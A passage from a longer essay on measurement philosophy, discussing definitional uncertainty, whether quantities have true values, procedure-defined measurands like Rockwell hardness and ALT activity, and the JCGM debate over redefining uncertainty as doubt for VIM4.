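VIM3's claim that a quantity has a set of true values depends on the argument that no definition contains enough detail to single out one value. The GUM had already made this argument in Annex D, using a sheet of material as an example.

In an example from JCGM (2008), the measurand is the thickness of a sheet at a stated temperature. The operator measures the sheet at one place with a micrometer, then corrects the reading for the micrometer's calibration, the temperature and the slight squeeze from the jaws. The corrected result estimates the thickness at that place. At another place the sheet was a little thicker, and that thickness would have fitted the definition equally well because the definition didn't specify where to measure. JCGM concludes that the true value itself has an "intrinsic" uncertainty, which the operator can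 estimate by measuring in several places. VIM3 renamed this "definitional uncertainty".

### The sheet in numbers

Suppose the sheet is 300 mm long and its thickness rises evenly from 1.98 mm at one end to 2.04 mm at the other. Every thickness in that range is equally common, so the distribution is rectangular with a half-width of 0.03 mm, and its standard deviation is 0.03/√3, or about 0.017 mm. The micrometer has a standard uncertainty of 0.002 mm. Combining the two gives a standard uncertainty of 0.0174 mm, so the micrometer adds almost nothing. A micrometer with a tenth of the uncertainty would only reduce this to 0.0173 mm.

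The customer can reduce the uncertainty more by changing the definition than the instrument maker can by improving the micrometer. Suppose the customer draws a dot 1 mm wide and asks for the thickness there. The sheet thickens by only 0.0002 mm across the dot, so the definition now contributes less than 0.0001 mm of uncertainty. The micrometer's 0.002 mm is now nearly the whole uncertainty, so a better micrometer would be worth buying.

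The customer could also ask for the mean thickness at 25 marked points on a grid. Differences between the points then stop being a source of uncertainty, because the definition includes all 25 thicknesses. Suppose the micrometer's 0.002 mm uncertainty consists of 0.0012 mm from random scatter and 0.0016 mm from calibration. Averaging 25 readings divides the scatter by five but does not change the calibration component, so the total falls to about 0.0016 mm.

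| Measurand | From the definition (mm) | From the micrometer (mm) | Combined (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thickness of the sheet | 0.0173 | 0.0020 | 0.0174 |
| The same, with a micrometer ten times better | 0.0173 | 0.0002 | 0.0173 |
| Thickness at the dot | under 0.0001 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |
| The same, with a micrometer ten times better | under 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Mean of 25 grid points | under 0.0001 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |

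VIM3 describes definitional uncertainty as the practical minimum uncertainty for any measurement of a given measurand, and adds that any change in the descriptive detail produces a different definitional uncertainty (JCGM). The table shows both points, but it doesn't show that the new measurands serve different purposes from the old one. Although the mean is 2.010 mm, a third of the sheet is too thick for a 2.02 mm slot, so a customer who wants to slide it into one needs to know the maximum thickness.

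"Uncertainty" is a slightly odd word for the 0.017 mm, because an operator who knew the thickness at every place on the sheet would still have to include it if the customer had only asked for "the thickness". The interval also can't be read in the usual way. With a coverage factor of 2, the operator reports 2.010 ± 0.035 mm. This includes the thickness at every place on the sheet, whereas a customer who assumed a normal distribution would expect about 95% coverage. One standard uncertainty either side of 2.010 mm covers 58% of the sheet's length, but this doesn't mean the operator has a 58% chance of being right.

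Chip makers have this problem at a much smaller scale. They need to know the width of the lines on a chip, and an industry roadmap sets a target of ± 0.17 nanometres for 2028. Dixson, Pintar and colleagues (2026), in *Titanic overconfidence*, point out that real lines often have a trapezoidal cross-section, so their width changes from top to bottom. If a line is 12 nanometres wide at the top and 14 at the bottom (invented figures), any width in between could be called the linewidth. That range is about six times as wide as the whole target interval. The definition has to name a height or specify an average. Even then, an electron microscope images individual lines while X-ray scattering averages over a large area, so the two instruments can measure different quantities under the same name.

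### From an incomplete definition to a set of true values

The argument relies on JCGM's definition of *true quantity value*, which counts any value consistent with the quantity's definition as true. In *True value and uncertainty in measurement*, Kacker explains that people define what he calls ordinary measurands by specifying only the conditions that affect them significantly. More than one value is therefore consistent with such a definition.

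The weak point is the word "consistent". The definition "the thickness of this sheet" is by itself consistent with 5 mm, and only the sheet rules that value out. The right set of values therefore depends on both the definition and the sheet. It includes 1.98 mm and 2.04 mm because those are the thicknesses at the sheet's two ends. But each is the one true value of a more specific quantity, the thickness at a particular place. So the example shows several quantities with one true value each, which is less surprising than a single quantity having many true values.

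Mari (2012), in *On the relations between error and uncertainty in measurement*, notes that the more surprising version, in which one quantity has several true values, is close to a contradiction, and calls the Uncertainty Approach "rather delicate" for this reason. If 1.98 mm and 2.04 mm are both true values of the same thickness, then the sheet is both 1.98 mm and 2.04 mm thick. Specifying where on the sheet each value applies removes the contradiction, but then they are values of two different thicknesses.

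In a talk later that year, *The (non-traditional) concept of measurement uncertainty*, Mari (2012) asked what VIM3 implies when definitional uncertainty is too large to neglect, and whether the measurand then has infinitely many values. The slides describe VIM3 as halfway through "a dangerous navigation" while the GUM stayed in harbour. Mari's answer in the talk was to deny that quantities have values in themselves. On this view, people assign values to represent quantities, and a value can be an interval as easily as a number. This removes the puzzle about sets, but it also removes the true value of a perfectly defined quantity, and the sheet doesn't support a conclusion that strong.

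Another possibility is that an incomplete definition picks out no value until somebody completes it. Suppose a man asks how tall the mayor's daughter is, and the mayor has three daughters. People would ask which daughter he means, not answer that she has three heights. Some philosophers of vagueness handle such cases by considering every reasonable way to complete the description. They count a statement as true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. On this view, "the sheet is thicker than 1.9 mm" is true and "the sheet is thicker than 2.1 mm" is false. "The sheet is 2.010 mm thick" is neither true nor false until the customer says where on the sheet to measure.

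This seems to me the better reading of the example, though it makes no difference to the laboratory's report.

Both interpretations give the range from 1.98 to 2.04 mm, but they imply different problems. If a quantity has many true values, then truth in measurement is unusual in some way, whereas if it has none until somebody completes the definition, the problem is that the description was unfinished.

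### Completing the definition

The natural reply to this argument is that a vague definition should be improved, and that its vagueness doesn't undermine the idea of a true value. In the GUM, JCGM itself advises anyone who wants a smaller uncertainty than the sheet allows to define the measurand more completely. *Truth and uncertainty* (von Clarmann, Compernolle and Hase, 2022), in which atmospheric scientists defend the older concept of error, adds that defining a quantity and assigning it a value are "quite different things". Its example is the height of the Colossus of Rhodes, which it treats as well defined although nobody can measure it today.

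The reply is right about truth, because the argument from incomplete definitions relies on the sheet having a definite thickness at each place and so can hardly show that there are no definite thicknesses. The reply is less convincing about how easily people can repair a definition, since even the height of the Colossus is ambiguous until somebody decides whether to include the pedestal.

According to JCGM, a complete description of a measurand would need an infinite amount of information, so adding detail never completes the definition. JCGM's definition of the speed of sound in dry air lists the proportions of four gases, the temperature and the pressure, yet it still implies infinite plane waves of vanishingly small amplitude, which no laboratory can produce. Similarly, the sheet's surfaces consist of atoms, and at that scale somebody has to decide where the sheet ends.

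Mari and colleagues object on practical grounds. They argue that most quantities people measure in daily life don't have a unique true value, and that redefining them to have one is not usually appropriate. It's true that a carpenter who asks how thick a board is doesn't want a grid of 25 points. But the carpenter works to the nearest millimetre, and at that resolution our sheet is 2 mm thick everywhere. Somebody who needs more accuracy can usually say what the measurement is for, as with the slot, and that purpose settles the definition. The definition is harder to settle when people have different purposes or can't say what theirs is.

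### True values that belong to a model

In *Modeling measurement*, Mari and Giordani keep a single true value even when the definition is incomplete. They distinguish the real quantity from the modelled one. A value can be true only of the modelled quantity, and the model can be more or less similar to the real object. Uncertainty covers both the value and the model's similarity to the object, because the model may leave something out.

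Their example is the area of a sheet of paper. People treat the sheet as a rectangle and multiply the lengths of two sides. If the sides are 297 mm and 210 mm, the rectangle has an area of exactly 62,370 mm², and within the model that is the one true value. But no real sheet is perfectly rectangular. If this one is 210.0 mm wide at one end and 210.4 mm at the other, with straight edges between, its area is about 62,430 mm². The person measuring has to include an allowance for that discrepancy of roughly 60 mm² in the uncertainty.

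The same treatment works for the sheet of material. An operator who speaks of "the thickness" has modelled the sheet as a slab with parallel faces, which has only one thickness. The real sheet is a wedge, and the 0.017 mm expresses how poorly the slab model fits it. A related paper, Giordani and Mari's *Measurement, Models, and Uncertainty*, divides uncertainty into a part due to the idealisation in a model and a part due to the model's realisation in the experiment. Here, treating the sheet as a slab contributes to the first part, and imperfect temperature control would contribute to the second.

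This account explains why laboratories can talk about the true value every day without difficulty. It also supports Mari and Giordani's fair criticism that the GUM introduces definitional uncertainty but then makes it irrelevant in practice by assuming it is negligible.

But a quantity can have a true value relative to a model even when the model fits the object badly. An operator who modelled the sheet as a slab would have a true value for its thickness even if the sheet were crumpled into a ball. The difficult questions are then about how similar the model is to the object, and judging that similarity seems to require facts about the object. The 60 mm² came from comparing the rectangle with a trapezium, which is a better model, and somebody could improve on the trapezium too. It is hard to say what makes each model better than the last unless the paper has some actual shape. Mari and Giordani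 don't deny this. They conclude that truth also applies to the values of some actual quantities, such as the readings on an instrument's display and the values of reference standards. They call these true values "operative" because people assign them by design and can revise them.

### Why fundamental constants are an exception

VIM3 treats a fundamental constant as having a single true value, but JCGM doesn't explain why. The sheet example suggests a possible reason. The sheet had many thicknesses because the definition didn't specify where to measure. According to current physics, however, all electrons have the same rest mass, regardless of place or temperature, so even the short definition "the rest mass of the electron" omits nothing that could change the value.

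The exception holds only if the theory is correct. If physicists found that the electron's mass had drifted over billions of years, they would have to add a date to the definition. They already do something similar for the fine-structure constant, which describes the strength of the electromagnetic force. Its effective value rises with the energy of the interaction, so physicists specify the low-energy limit.

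A constant can have a single true value that people know rather poorly. Physicists know Newton's gravitational constant to about 22 parts per million. The laboratory that measured the one-metre steel rod with a standard uncertainty of 3.7 micrometres knew its length to about 4 parts per million. (The speed of light is a different matter, because metrologists fixed its numerical value in 1983 and use it to define the metre.)

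### Quantities defined by a procedure

Metrologists can also complete a definition by specifying a procedure and defining the quantity as whatever it yields. For example, paper is soft, so its thickness depends on how hard the micrometer presses. Under ISO (1988), an international standard for paper and board, the tester measures the thickness under a specified static load. The compression from that load is part of the measurand, so correcting for it would make the result wrong. In the GUM's example, by contrast, the operator subtracts the effect of the micrometer's pressure.

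Rockwell hardness depends on the measurement procedure even more than paper thickness does, because paper has a thickness before anyone presses it. In the Rockwell C test, which engineers use for hard steel, a machine presses a diamond cone into the metal with a small force of about 98 newtons and records the depth. It raises the force to about 1,471 newtons, holds it for a few seconds, returns to the small force and measures the depth again. The tester divides the increase in depth by 0.002 mm and subtracts the result from 100. An increase of 0.080 mm therefore gives a hardness of 100 − 40 = 60.

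No physical law determines the choice of that cone, those forces or the number 100. The Vickers test, which is based on the size of the dent left by a diamond pyramid, gives a quite different number for the same steel. Engineers convert between the two scales with tables compiled from experiments. The two tests measure related but different ways in which metal resists denting, rather than estimating a single underlying hardness with different errors.

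The other example, from medicine, is the measurement of alanine transaminase (ALT), an enzyme that leaks into the blood from damaged liver cells. Laboratories usually measure its catalytic activity, or how fast it works, instead of its amount. They mix the patient's serum with the substances ALT acts on, and a second enzyme converts one of the products in a reaction that uses up the compound NADH. NADH absorbs ultraviolet light, so the technician can follow the reaction by measuring how fast the absorption falls. A faster fall means higher catalytic activity.

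An enzyme's speed depends on its surroundings. The International Federation of Clinical Chemistry's reference procedure therefore fixes the temperature at 37 °C and specifies the acidity and the concentration of each ingredient. At 30 °C the same serum would give a lower figure, which would be wrong for a laboratory that claimed to follow the 37 °C procedure but correct for one that had defined the activity at 30 °C.

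A procedure doesn't remove definitional uncertainty altogether. Standards for the Rockwell test allow a range of holding times, and the metal creeps a little under the force, so the result depends slightly on the time chosen. A steel block is also slightly harder in some places than in others, and each test leaves a dent, so nobody can repeat it in exactly the same place.

Bias still has a clear meaning for anyone who carries out the procedure. A worn diamond or a water bath at 36 °C will shift the results, and a laboratory can detect the shift by comparing its results with those from a machine or bath in good order. It can also check a quicker method against the reference procedure. BSI's *Thermal insulating products for building applications*, a standard for measuring the thickness of insulation, permits other methods only if the user has established a correlation with the reference method.

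The reference procedure's results are correct by definition, so asking whether the procedure itself is biased makes sense only with another measurand in mind. ALT needs a form of vitamin B6 to work, and the reference procedure adds plenty of it to the mixture. For a patient who is short of the vitamin, the result will be higher than the enzyme's activity in the patient's own blood. A doctor could reasonably complain about this, but the complaint concerns the activity in the blood, which is a different quantity and would need its own definition. Similarly, though metrologists don't make the comparison, the call centre manager's count of finished calls may be accurate, and anyone who says it is misleading has to say what else it should have measured.

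## Does measurement uncertainty need a true value to refer to?

When a laboratory reports a rod's length as 1000.050 ± 0.007 mm, many metrologists would say the laboratory is uncertain about the rod's true length. Others would say that the ± 0.007 mm describes the lengths the laboratory could reasonably report given its evidence, and that it can be defined without mentioning a true length. Both camps get the 0.007 mm from the same calculation, so for years the disagreement made little practical difference. It became a problem for the committee after 2021, when the working group that writes the GUM began discussing a new definition of uncertainty as a kind of doubt. The working group that writes the vocabulary has kept the old definition in its draft of VIM4.

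### Unknowable values in definitions

Von Clarmann and colleagues, who work on satellite measurements of the atmosphere, make a detailed case for true values. JCGM had complained that error depends on a true value, which nobody can know. They reply that people often define things they can't find out. Physicists have a clear idea of what the temperature at the centre of the Sun is, for example, although nobody can put a thermometer there. (Their other example, the Colossus of Rhodes, came from a referee. The draft had used the weight of Thomas Bayes and the height of David Hume, and Possolo (2021), in *Truth and Uncertainty at the Crossroads*, a published review, asked for something in better taste.)

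An unknowable true value is a problem only for someone who insists on an *operational definition*, which defines a term by a procedure for assigning it a value. JCGM calls the GUM's definition of uncertainty operational. Von Clarmann and colleagues object that the GUM offers several procedures, which can give different answers. For the 50 mm rod, a rectangular distribution for the temperature gave a total uncertainty of 1.02 µm and a triangular one gave 0.91 µm, so a strictly operational definition would define two different uncertainties. They also point out that, according to JCGM, people evaluate uncertainty from the same data whichever concept they prefer, so if the procedure fixes the meaning, the old and new concepts must be the same.

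JCGM probably used "operational" more loosely, to mean that the definition concerns things available to the operator. This reading would answer these objections, but it would also remove the reason for keeping unknowable values out of definitions.

### Does "the measurand" bring the true value back?

In the GUM's definition, uncertainty describes the dispersion of the values that people could reasonably attribute to the measurand, which is a quantity. Von Clarmann and colleagues cite another JCGM document that equates a quantity with its true value, and conclude that uncertainty still refers to the true value "through the back door".

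This substitution is a little hasty, because a length is not the same as a value that somebody attributes to it. But the point doesn't depend on the substitution. If an operator reasonably attributes 1000.050 mm to the rod, their reasons, such as the readings, the thermometer's certificate and the expansion coefficient of steel, are all reasons to think the rod is about that long.

Systematic effects raise the same problem. The thermometer that read half a degree low made every length 6 µm too long, and "too long" implies a comparison with some other length. The paper argues that JCGM never explains how to understand a systematic effect except as a deviation from the true value. One could answer that the lengths were too long compared with those obtained using a better thermometer, which works well enough as long as a better thermometer is available.

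The argument about probability is stronger. JCGM treats probability as degree of belief so that an operator can assign a distribution to an instrument's fixed offset without knowing the offset. The operator can assign a distribution to the true length in the same way, so not knowing the true value is no longer an objection to error analysis. The paper calls it "untenable and inconsistent" to use subjective probability where it helps and ignore it where it would reconcile the two concepts.

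People often measure things to test a theory, and then they need to know how far a result might be from the actual state of affairs. Von Clarmann and colleagues mention Kepler, who worked out the orbit of Mars from Tycho Brahe's observations. One of his models, with a circular orbit, differed from Brahe's observations by as much as 8 arcminutes, about a quarter of the width of the full Moon. Kepler was sure that Brahe could not have been so far off, so he rejected the circle and eventually arrived at the ellipse.

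Kepler could reject a circular orbit over a gap of 8 arcminutes only if Brahe's accuracy concerned where Mars actually was. If it had concerned only the positions Brahe could reasonably have reported, the gap would have meant that Kepler and Brahe attributed different positions to Mars, and the circular orbit might still have been right. Kepler wanted to know where the planet went, so it would not have been enough for him to predict observations without mentioning Mars itself.

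A smaller argument concerns the sensitivity coefficients in the law of propagation. Suppose an operator measures the side of a square plate as 10 mm, with a standard uncertainty of 0.1 mm, and wants its area. The area changes by 2 × 10 = 20 mm² for each millimetre of side, so its standard uncertainty is 2 mm². If the side were 12 mm, the coefficient would be 24 and the uncertainty 2.4 mm², so the operator relies on the side being near 10 mm. The paper argues that anyone who denies even approximate knowledge of the true value can't justify using 10. A follower of the GUM could say that 10 mm is the value best supported by the evidence, but this sounds much like saying that the side is probably close to 10 mm.

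### Reasoning backwards from a reading

Von Clarmann and colleagues also think the GUM's method doesn't calculate what its definition describes. As they see it, the law of propagation starts with a true value and an imperfect procedure, and gives the distribution of possible results. But the operator already has a result and wants to know which values the measurand might have, so the reasoning has to go the other way.

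Their example is Covid-19. According to German figures from 2020, about half of people with the disease had a fever, but that didn't mean a person with a fever had a 50% chance of having Covid-19. That probability also depends on how common the disease is and how many people have a fever for other reasons. Ignoring these factors is called the base-rate fallacy.

The same thing can happen with a rod. Suppose a machine makes rods whose lengths vary around 50 mm with a standard deviation of 1 µm. An inspector checks them with a quick gauge that has a standard uncertainty of 2 µm, and the reading for one rod is 4 µm over 50 mm. With a coverage factor of 2, the inspector reports that the rod is 4 ± 4 µm over, an interval from 0 to 8 µm. But hardly any rods are 4 µm over, because that is four standard deviations above the average. It is much more common for the gauge to read a few micrometres high.

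If the distributions are normal, Bayes's theorem weights each of the two pieces of information by the inverse of its variance. The machine's record has a weight of 1/1² = 1 and the reading 1/2² = 0.25. The best estimate is therefore (1 × 0 + 0.25 × 4)/1.25 = 0.8 µm above 50 mm, with a standard uncertainty of √(1/1.25), or about 0.9 µm. About 19% of the rods that give this reading are shorter than 50 mm and so lie outside the inspector's 95% interval.

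The inspector can avoid the fallacy by using the machine's record, but such records are often unavailable. Another option is to treat all lengths as equally probable before measuring, which reproduces the inspector's 4 ± 4 µm. This runs into Muller's objection about x and x². In the paper's example, someone who treats every total volume of small particles in the air as equally probable can't also treat every total surface area that way. A third option is to report a *likelihood*, how probable the reading would be for each possible length, and to stop treating the interval as a probability statement about the length. The paper concedes that these difficulties could justify some reluctance about true values, but JCGM doesn't make that argument in the GUM.

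Possolo, a statistician at the American standards institute NIST, agreed with the paper's main conclusion but considered this part a digression. He asked the authors to delete it, but they kept it. He also pointed out that the GUM never uses the word "Bayes" and uses "Bayesian" only once, in the title of a reference.

The rod example supports their case, though perhaps less than they think. The base rate is a fact about the rods' lengths, and it makes the inspector's interval misleading even though the inspector used the gauge correctly. But an opponent could replace "the rod's length" throughout with "the length a very good laboratory would report", and about 19% of these rods would still come out below 50 mm. So the example shows that uncertainty must refer to something beyond the inspector's own reading, but not that this must be a true value.

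### Leaving true values out of the definition

Kacker takes the opposite view. On his reading of the GUM, uncertainty concerns only the values that people assign to a measurand after measuring it. Uncertainty therefore applies both to a measurand with one true value and to an incompletely defined measurand, which has a range of true values.

Laboratory calibration seems to fit this view, because nobody in the chain of comparisons uses a true value. An inspector checks a shop's scale using the certified value of a one-kilogram mass, and whoever certified that mass used the assigned value of a better one.

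But the people who assign these values mean them to estimate true values. *Nanoscale reference and test materials for the validation of characterization methods* says that reference values "should be good estimates of the true values", and Possolo quotes a similar statement from NIST about the certified values of its own reference materials. Producers also check their values, which nobody would need to do if assigning a value were only a decision. For one nanoscale reference material, a laboratory measured the edge length of the particles with a calibrated electron microscope, then checked the result with two other microscopes and operators and with X-ray scattering, an independent method. An independent method seems to make a better check because similar methods might share a fault and agree on the wrong length. That is hard to explain if the laboratory only compared some assigned values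 with others, as someone who wants to do without true values could argue.

Mari and colleagues defend the more modest position that metrologists can define uncertainty without *explicitly* referring to true values. They reason that because people designed measurement, metrologists have to decide how to define measurement uncertainty, within the usual rules of terminology, rather than discover its meaning in nature.

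The GUM's definition refers to values that people attribute to the quantity being measured, so the paper counts them as measured values, not true ones. A metrologist who believes in true values can read a "reasonable" attribution as one that is probably close to the true value, while one who doesn't can read it as one that makes good use of the information from the measurement.

The paper takes no position on whether true values exist or on when a quantity has only one, so it is compatible with some of Mari's earlier work. Von Clarmann and colleagues list a 2014 chapter by Mari and Giordani among works that, like theirs, raise doubts about dispensing with true values. They also list Ehrlich and a 2015 chapter by Grégis, "Can we dispense with the notion of 'true value' in metrology?" Someone can doubt that metrology as a whole could do without the concept of a true value and still prefer to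 leave it out of one definition.

In *Fundamental concepts of metrology*, a talk to European metrologists, Mari (2025) said that a "public and transparent statement of reliability" distinguishes a measurement result from an opinion, and added that this was not a matter of truth. This is a reasonable account of what laboratories provide, but a statement of reliability can itself be good or bad. Similarly, we can define a bookmaker's odds without mentioning which horse wins, but we have to look at the results to judge whether the bookmaker is any good.

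### What would make a 95% interval wrong?

The laboratory gives an interval of 1000.043 to 1000.057 mm for the one-metre rod, with about 95% confidence. People who disagree about true values should be able to say what would make that claim wrong.

For someone who believes in a true length, an interval misses if that length lies outside it. A single miss doesn't show that the 95% is wrong. It is wrong only if, over many measurements, the intervals miss much more or much less often than one time in twenty. Someone has to choose which measurements to count, and the miss rate depends on that choice. The inspector's intervals contain the rod's length about 95% of the time over all the rods the machine makes, but only about 81% of the time for rods that read 4 µm over.

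Nobody can directly count the intervals that miss, because the true lengths are unknown. The measurand may also be incompletely defined. If a customer asks for "the thickness" of the uneven sheet, it isn't clear which thickness the interval should contain. Kacker concludes that a stated coverage probability doesn't apply to a measurand with a range of true values. Where it does apply, he thinks it is "never strictly correct". A laboratory could give an interval that includes every thickness on the sheet, but a 95% coverage probability would then have nothing to describe.

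People who treat probability as degree of belief can check instead whether an operator's beliefs are coherent. Suppose the operator is 95% sure that the length is inside the interval and 10% sure that it is outside. The operator would pay 95p for a ticket worth £1 if the length is inside, and 10p for a ticket worth £1 if it is outside. These beliefs are incoherent because exactly one ticket pays, so the operator spends £1.05 to get £1 back, whatever the length is.

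But coherence is a weak test. The operator whose thermometer had drifted by two degrees had coherent beliefs and still reported a length 24 µm too long, with an interval of ± 7 µm. The betting example also omits the fact that somebody has to decide which ticket pays.

A better measurement could settle the bet. Suppose the operator with the drifting thermometer reports 1000.068 mm, and a national laboratory then measures the rod as 1000.044 mm with a standard uncertainty of 0.5 µm. The standard uncertainty of the difference is √(3.7² + 0.5²), or about 3.7 µm, so the results are more than six standard uncertainties apart. At least one laboratory has overlooked something, and someone should check the thermometers.

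Von Clarmann and colleagues admit that nobody can prove an error budget complete. They recommend keeping an estimate of systematic error until two instruments differ by more than their combined estimates allow. Such a difference means that at least one estimate is too low. If the estimates survive severe tests, it is rational to rely on them. Metrologists have made many such comparisons, and the results have not always been reassuring.

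The difficult case is when the results agree but share a fault. Suppose both laboratories had calibrated their thermometers against the same bad standard, so that both reported about 1000.068 mm. Someone who believes in true lengths can say that both results are wrong, but someone who relies only on agreement can't say so until a third laboratory measures the rod using an independent thermometer. Nearly everyone would then say that the first two results had been wrong from the start, which is hard to understand unless the rod already had a length. Someone who wants to avoid true values could say that the first two results would always have disagreed with an independent one, had anybody obtained it. This position is consistent, but it comes close to what most people mean by a true length.

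In practice, laboratories can only compare results, but a true value gives them a reason to do so. It also explains why an independent thermometer is a better check than a second one calibrated against the same standard. Metrologists can define uncertainty without a true value more easily than they can explain what went wrong with a thermometer without one. Metrologists don't draw the parallel, but Goodhart failure is probably also easier to define without a true objective than to explain without one. A call centre manager who claims that service got worse still has to say what finding would prove the claim wrong.

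### Uncertainty as doubt

The GUM's working group first published its new account of uncertainty in JCGM's 2023 introduction to the GUM, which ISO and IEC issued as their own guide in 2024. The introduction describes uncertainty as the doubt about the true value that remains after a measurement. The version proposed for VIM4 omits "true" and refers to "doubt about the value of the measurand that remains after making a measurement". According to a JCGM background note, the drafters considered "true" redundant, which is also why the GUM had avoided it thirty years earlier, so they did not mean to change what the doubt is about.

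| Definition | What uncertainty is | What it concerns | Mentions a true value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUM (main text) and VIM3 | A parameter | Dispersion of the values attributed to the measurand | No |
| Introduction to the GUM, 2023 | Doubt | The true value of the measurand | Yes |
| Proposal for VIM4, 2025 | Doubt | The value of the measurand | No, as redundant |
| Mari and colleagues, 2025 | A mathematical entity | Dispersion of the values people could reasonably attribute to the measurand | No |

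The convener of the GUM's working group presented the proposal in a set of slides, *Measurement uncertainty* (Bich, 2025). The slides attribute the wording to Possolo, who had used it in NIST's quality manual. Possolo's 2021 review says something similar, treating error and uncertainty as complementary ways of interpreting the doubt about the true value. He compares uncertainty to a fog around the true value and calls error the source of the fog. To him, the GUM's suggestion that uncertainty, error and true value should be uncoupled seems at odds with what measurement scientists do.

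Possolo also thinks people exaggerate the conflict. He counts 131 uses of the word "error" in the GUM, not all of them disapproving. He quotes Eisenhart and Collé, who in 1980, well before the GUM, defined uncertainty as a credible estimate of the likely limits to a value's "actual error". NIST likewise describes uncertainty with a probability distribution that expresses how well someone believes they know the true value.

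One of Bich's two main reasons for the change is that the current definition, a "non-negative parameter", is too close to the definition of standard uncertainty. For the one-metre rod, 3.7 µm and 7 µm are both non-negative parameters that describe the dispersion, so people can call either one "the uncertainty". Under the new definition, the uncertainty is the operator's state of mind, and these figures are two ways of expressing it.

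The other reason is that many modern measurements don't produce a single number. The position of a hole in a metal plate has two coordinates, and the errors in them may be related, so expressing the uncertainty takes a small table of variances and covariances. When a computer sorts blood cells into types, the result is a category, and a standard deviation makes no sense for it. Doubt about the answer makes sense in both cases, and Bich mentions that the idea would also apply easily to classification by AI.

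Mari and colleagues, all members of the vocabulary's working group, object that the 2023 definition makes three "radical changes". The first, they say, is that it turns uncertainty from a mathematical entity into a psychological one. They joke that an uncertainty budget would become a list of doubts for a psychologist to study, which is a little unfair, since Bich's operators would still list standard deviations. But they answer the argument from generality well. They agree that "parameter" is too narrow and suggest replacing it with "mathematical entity", which would include the table of variances for the hole in the plate.

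IUPAC, the chemists' union, had already suggested deleting "parameter" from the first draft of VIM4. According to a table of replies published by BIPM, the working group refused because the draft treated uncertainty only as quantitative and because "parameter" matched the wording of VIM3 and the GUM. Both sides can cite the GUM, which states that "uncertainty" means doubt but also uses the word for quantitative measures of doubt, and formally defines it as a parameter.

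The second objection is that the doubt used to concern the validity of a measured value that the laboratory itself produced, but now concerns a truth that is generally unknown. Bich defends the true value as a key element of estimation theory, on which the treatment of data rests. In the simplest statistical model of a measurement, the measured value equals the true value plus an error, and the statistician tries to estimate the true value. Mari and colleagues reply that the parameters of a statistical model certainly have true values, but that laboratories measure the properties of objects. They want metrologists to adapt their mathematics to what they know about the world, rather than the reverse.

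That is sensible advice, but "the validity of the measured value" needs explaining too. They say it could mean that the measured value is a true value, that it properly conveys the information from the measurement, that nobody made a mistake in obtaining or recording it, or possibly something else. They regard this flexibility as an advantage. It probably is one for a committee that works by consensus, but it is less helpful to an operator who wants to know whether an interval is wrong.

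The third objection is that if uncertainty is doubt about *the* value of a measurand, it seems to apply only to measurands that have exactly one. Bich acknowledges that uniqueness is controversial and cites a GUM clause on phenomena that can only be represented as a distribution of values, where the measurands are the quantities that describe the distribution. For the uneven sheet, the customer could ask for the smallest, average and largest thickness, each of which has one value. Mari and colleagues answer that most everyday measurands aren't like this and that a basic concept should cover them as they are.

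Bich assures laboratories that the new definition will have "no impact whatsoever" on what they do. This is true for the rod but may not be for the sheet. Suppose an operator has measured the sheet everywhere and knows its thickness at each place to within 0.002 mm, and so has almost no doubt about it. If the customer asks only for "the thickness", the GUM's method still gives a standard uncertainty of about 0.017 mm, nearly all of it because "the thickness" is incompletely defined. It isn't obvious that this would count as uncertainty if uncertainty were defined as doubt. Perhaps the operator should ask the customer which thickness they want, but then the new definition would have changed laboratory practice.

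### The webinar and the draft vocabulary

The GUM's working group agreed on its new definition internally, then set up a joint task group with the vocabulary group to find a shared definition. JCGM announced in the background note for a public webinar that the two groups had reached a consensus. According to the minutes of JCGM's January 2026 meeting, however, they agreed on ten other entries related to uncertainty but not on the definition of uncertainty itself, because the vocabulary group doubted that people would accept so radical a change.

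More than 900 people attended the webinar on 2 July 2025, and about 450 answered two questions online. Two thirds favoured putting the new definition in VIM4, and half said they needed more justification to form an opinion. If everyone answered both questions, at least a sixth, or about 75 people, supported the definition while also saying they couldn't yet form an opinion on it. The minutes suggest that the questions may have confused some people.

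The poll therefore gives only weak support to the proposal. About 300 people were in favour, roughly a third of the audience, and the chair had said at the start that the aim was a snapshot of opinion, not a formal vote. A significant number of members of the vocabulary group also felt that the webinar had not presented all sides evenly. Some of them later wrote the paper by Mari and colleagues.

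The group then went back to the definition in VIM3, which comes almost word for word from the GUM. JCGM's minutes describe this as a default. The organisers had intended to tell people more about the proposal, but progress was slow and the group wanted to release its draft. Ehrlich, who convenes the group, warned the committee that leaving the new definition out might now annoy people as much as including it would have.

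The draft is similarly accommodating about true values. In the public ballot version, ISO/IEC define error, accuracy and trueness relative to reference values, and treat true values as one kind of reference value. VIM3 had already done this for error, but it still defined accuracy as closeness to a true value. According to the draft's introduction, the new approach provides "flexibility for the differing perspectives" on the term "true value".

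Another change seems more favourable to true values. The drafters now interpret an equation such as *m* = 0.1234 kg as a statement that the mass of an object and 0.1234 times the kilogram are the same mass. If that is right, anyone who writes the equation is making a claim about the object that is either true or false.

In January 2026 the committee decided to send the draft to its member organisations for a vote on publication, and the ISO ballot closed on 14 July 2026. The committee would consider editorial comments before publishing an accepted draft, but would keep substantial technical ones for a later edition. The vote therefore could not bring the new definition into the vocabulary, because approval would publish a VIM4 with the old one and rejection would leave VIM3 in force. As a result, JCGM's two main documents disagree. The vocabulary defines uncertainty as a parameter that describes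 the dispersion of values, while the introduction to the GUM describes it as doubt about the true value.

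## How do metrologists detect error when nobody knows the true value?

Metrologists look for error by measuring the same thing several times, preferably with methods that are unlikely to share the same errors, and checking whether the results differ by more than their uncertainties can explain. Comparing results from different laboratories can expose errors that differ between them, but not an error they all share.

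### The chain from a shop scale to the kilogram

The inspector who checks a shop's scale relies on a chain of calibrations. A calibration laboratory certified the inspector's one-kilogram mass by comparing it with a better one, whose value came from a national laboratory. *Assessing Differences Between Results* (Kacker, Kessel and Sommer, 2010) explains that a traceable result needs an unbroken chain, and that each calibration in it adds to the uncertainty. Suppose the national laboratory's value has a standard uncertainty of 20 micrograms (µg), and the next two calibrations add 50 µg and 200 µg. The inspector's mass then has a standard uncertainty of √(20² + 50² + 200²), or about 207 µg. That is small enough for the inspector to use the mass's value as the reference when calculating the scale's error.

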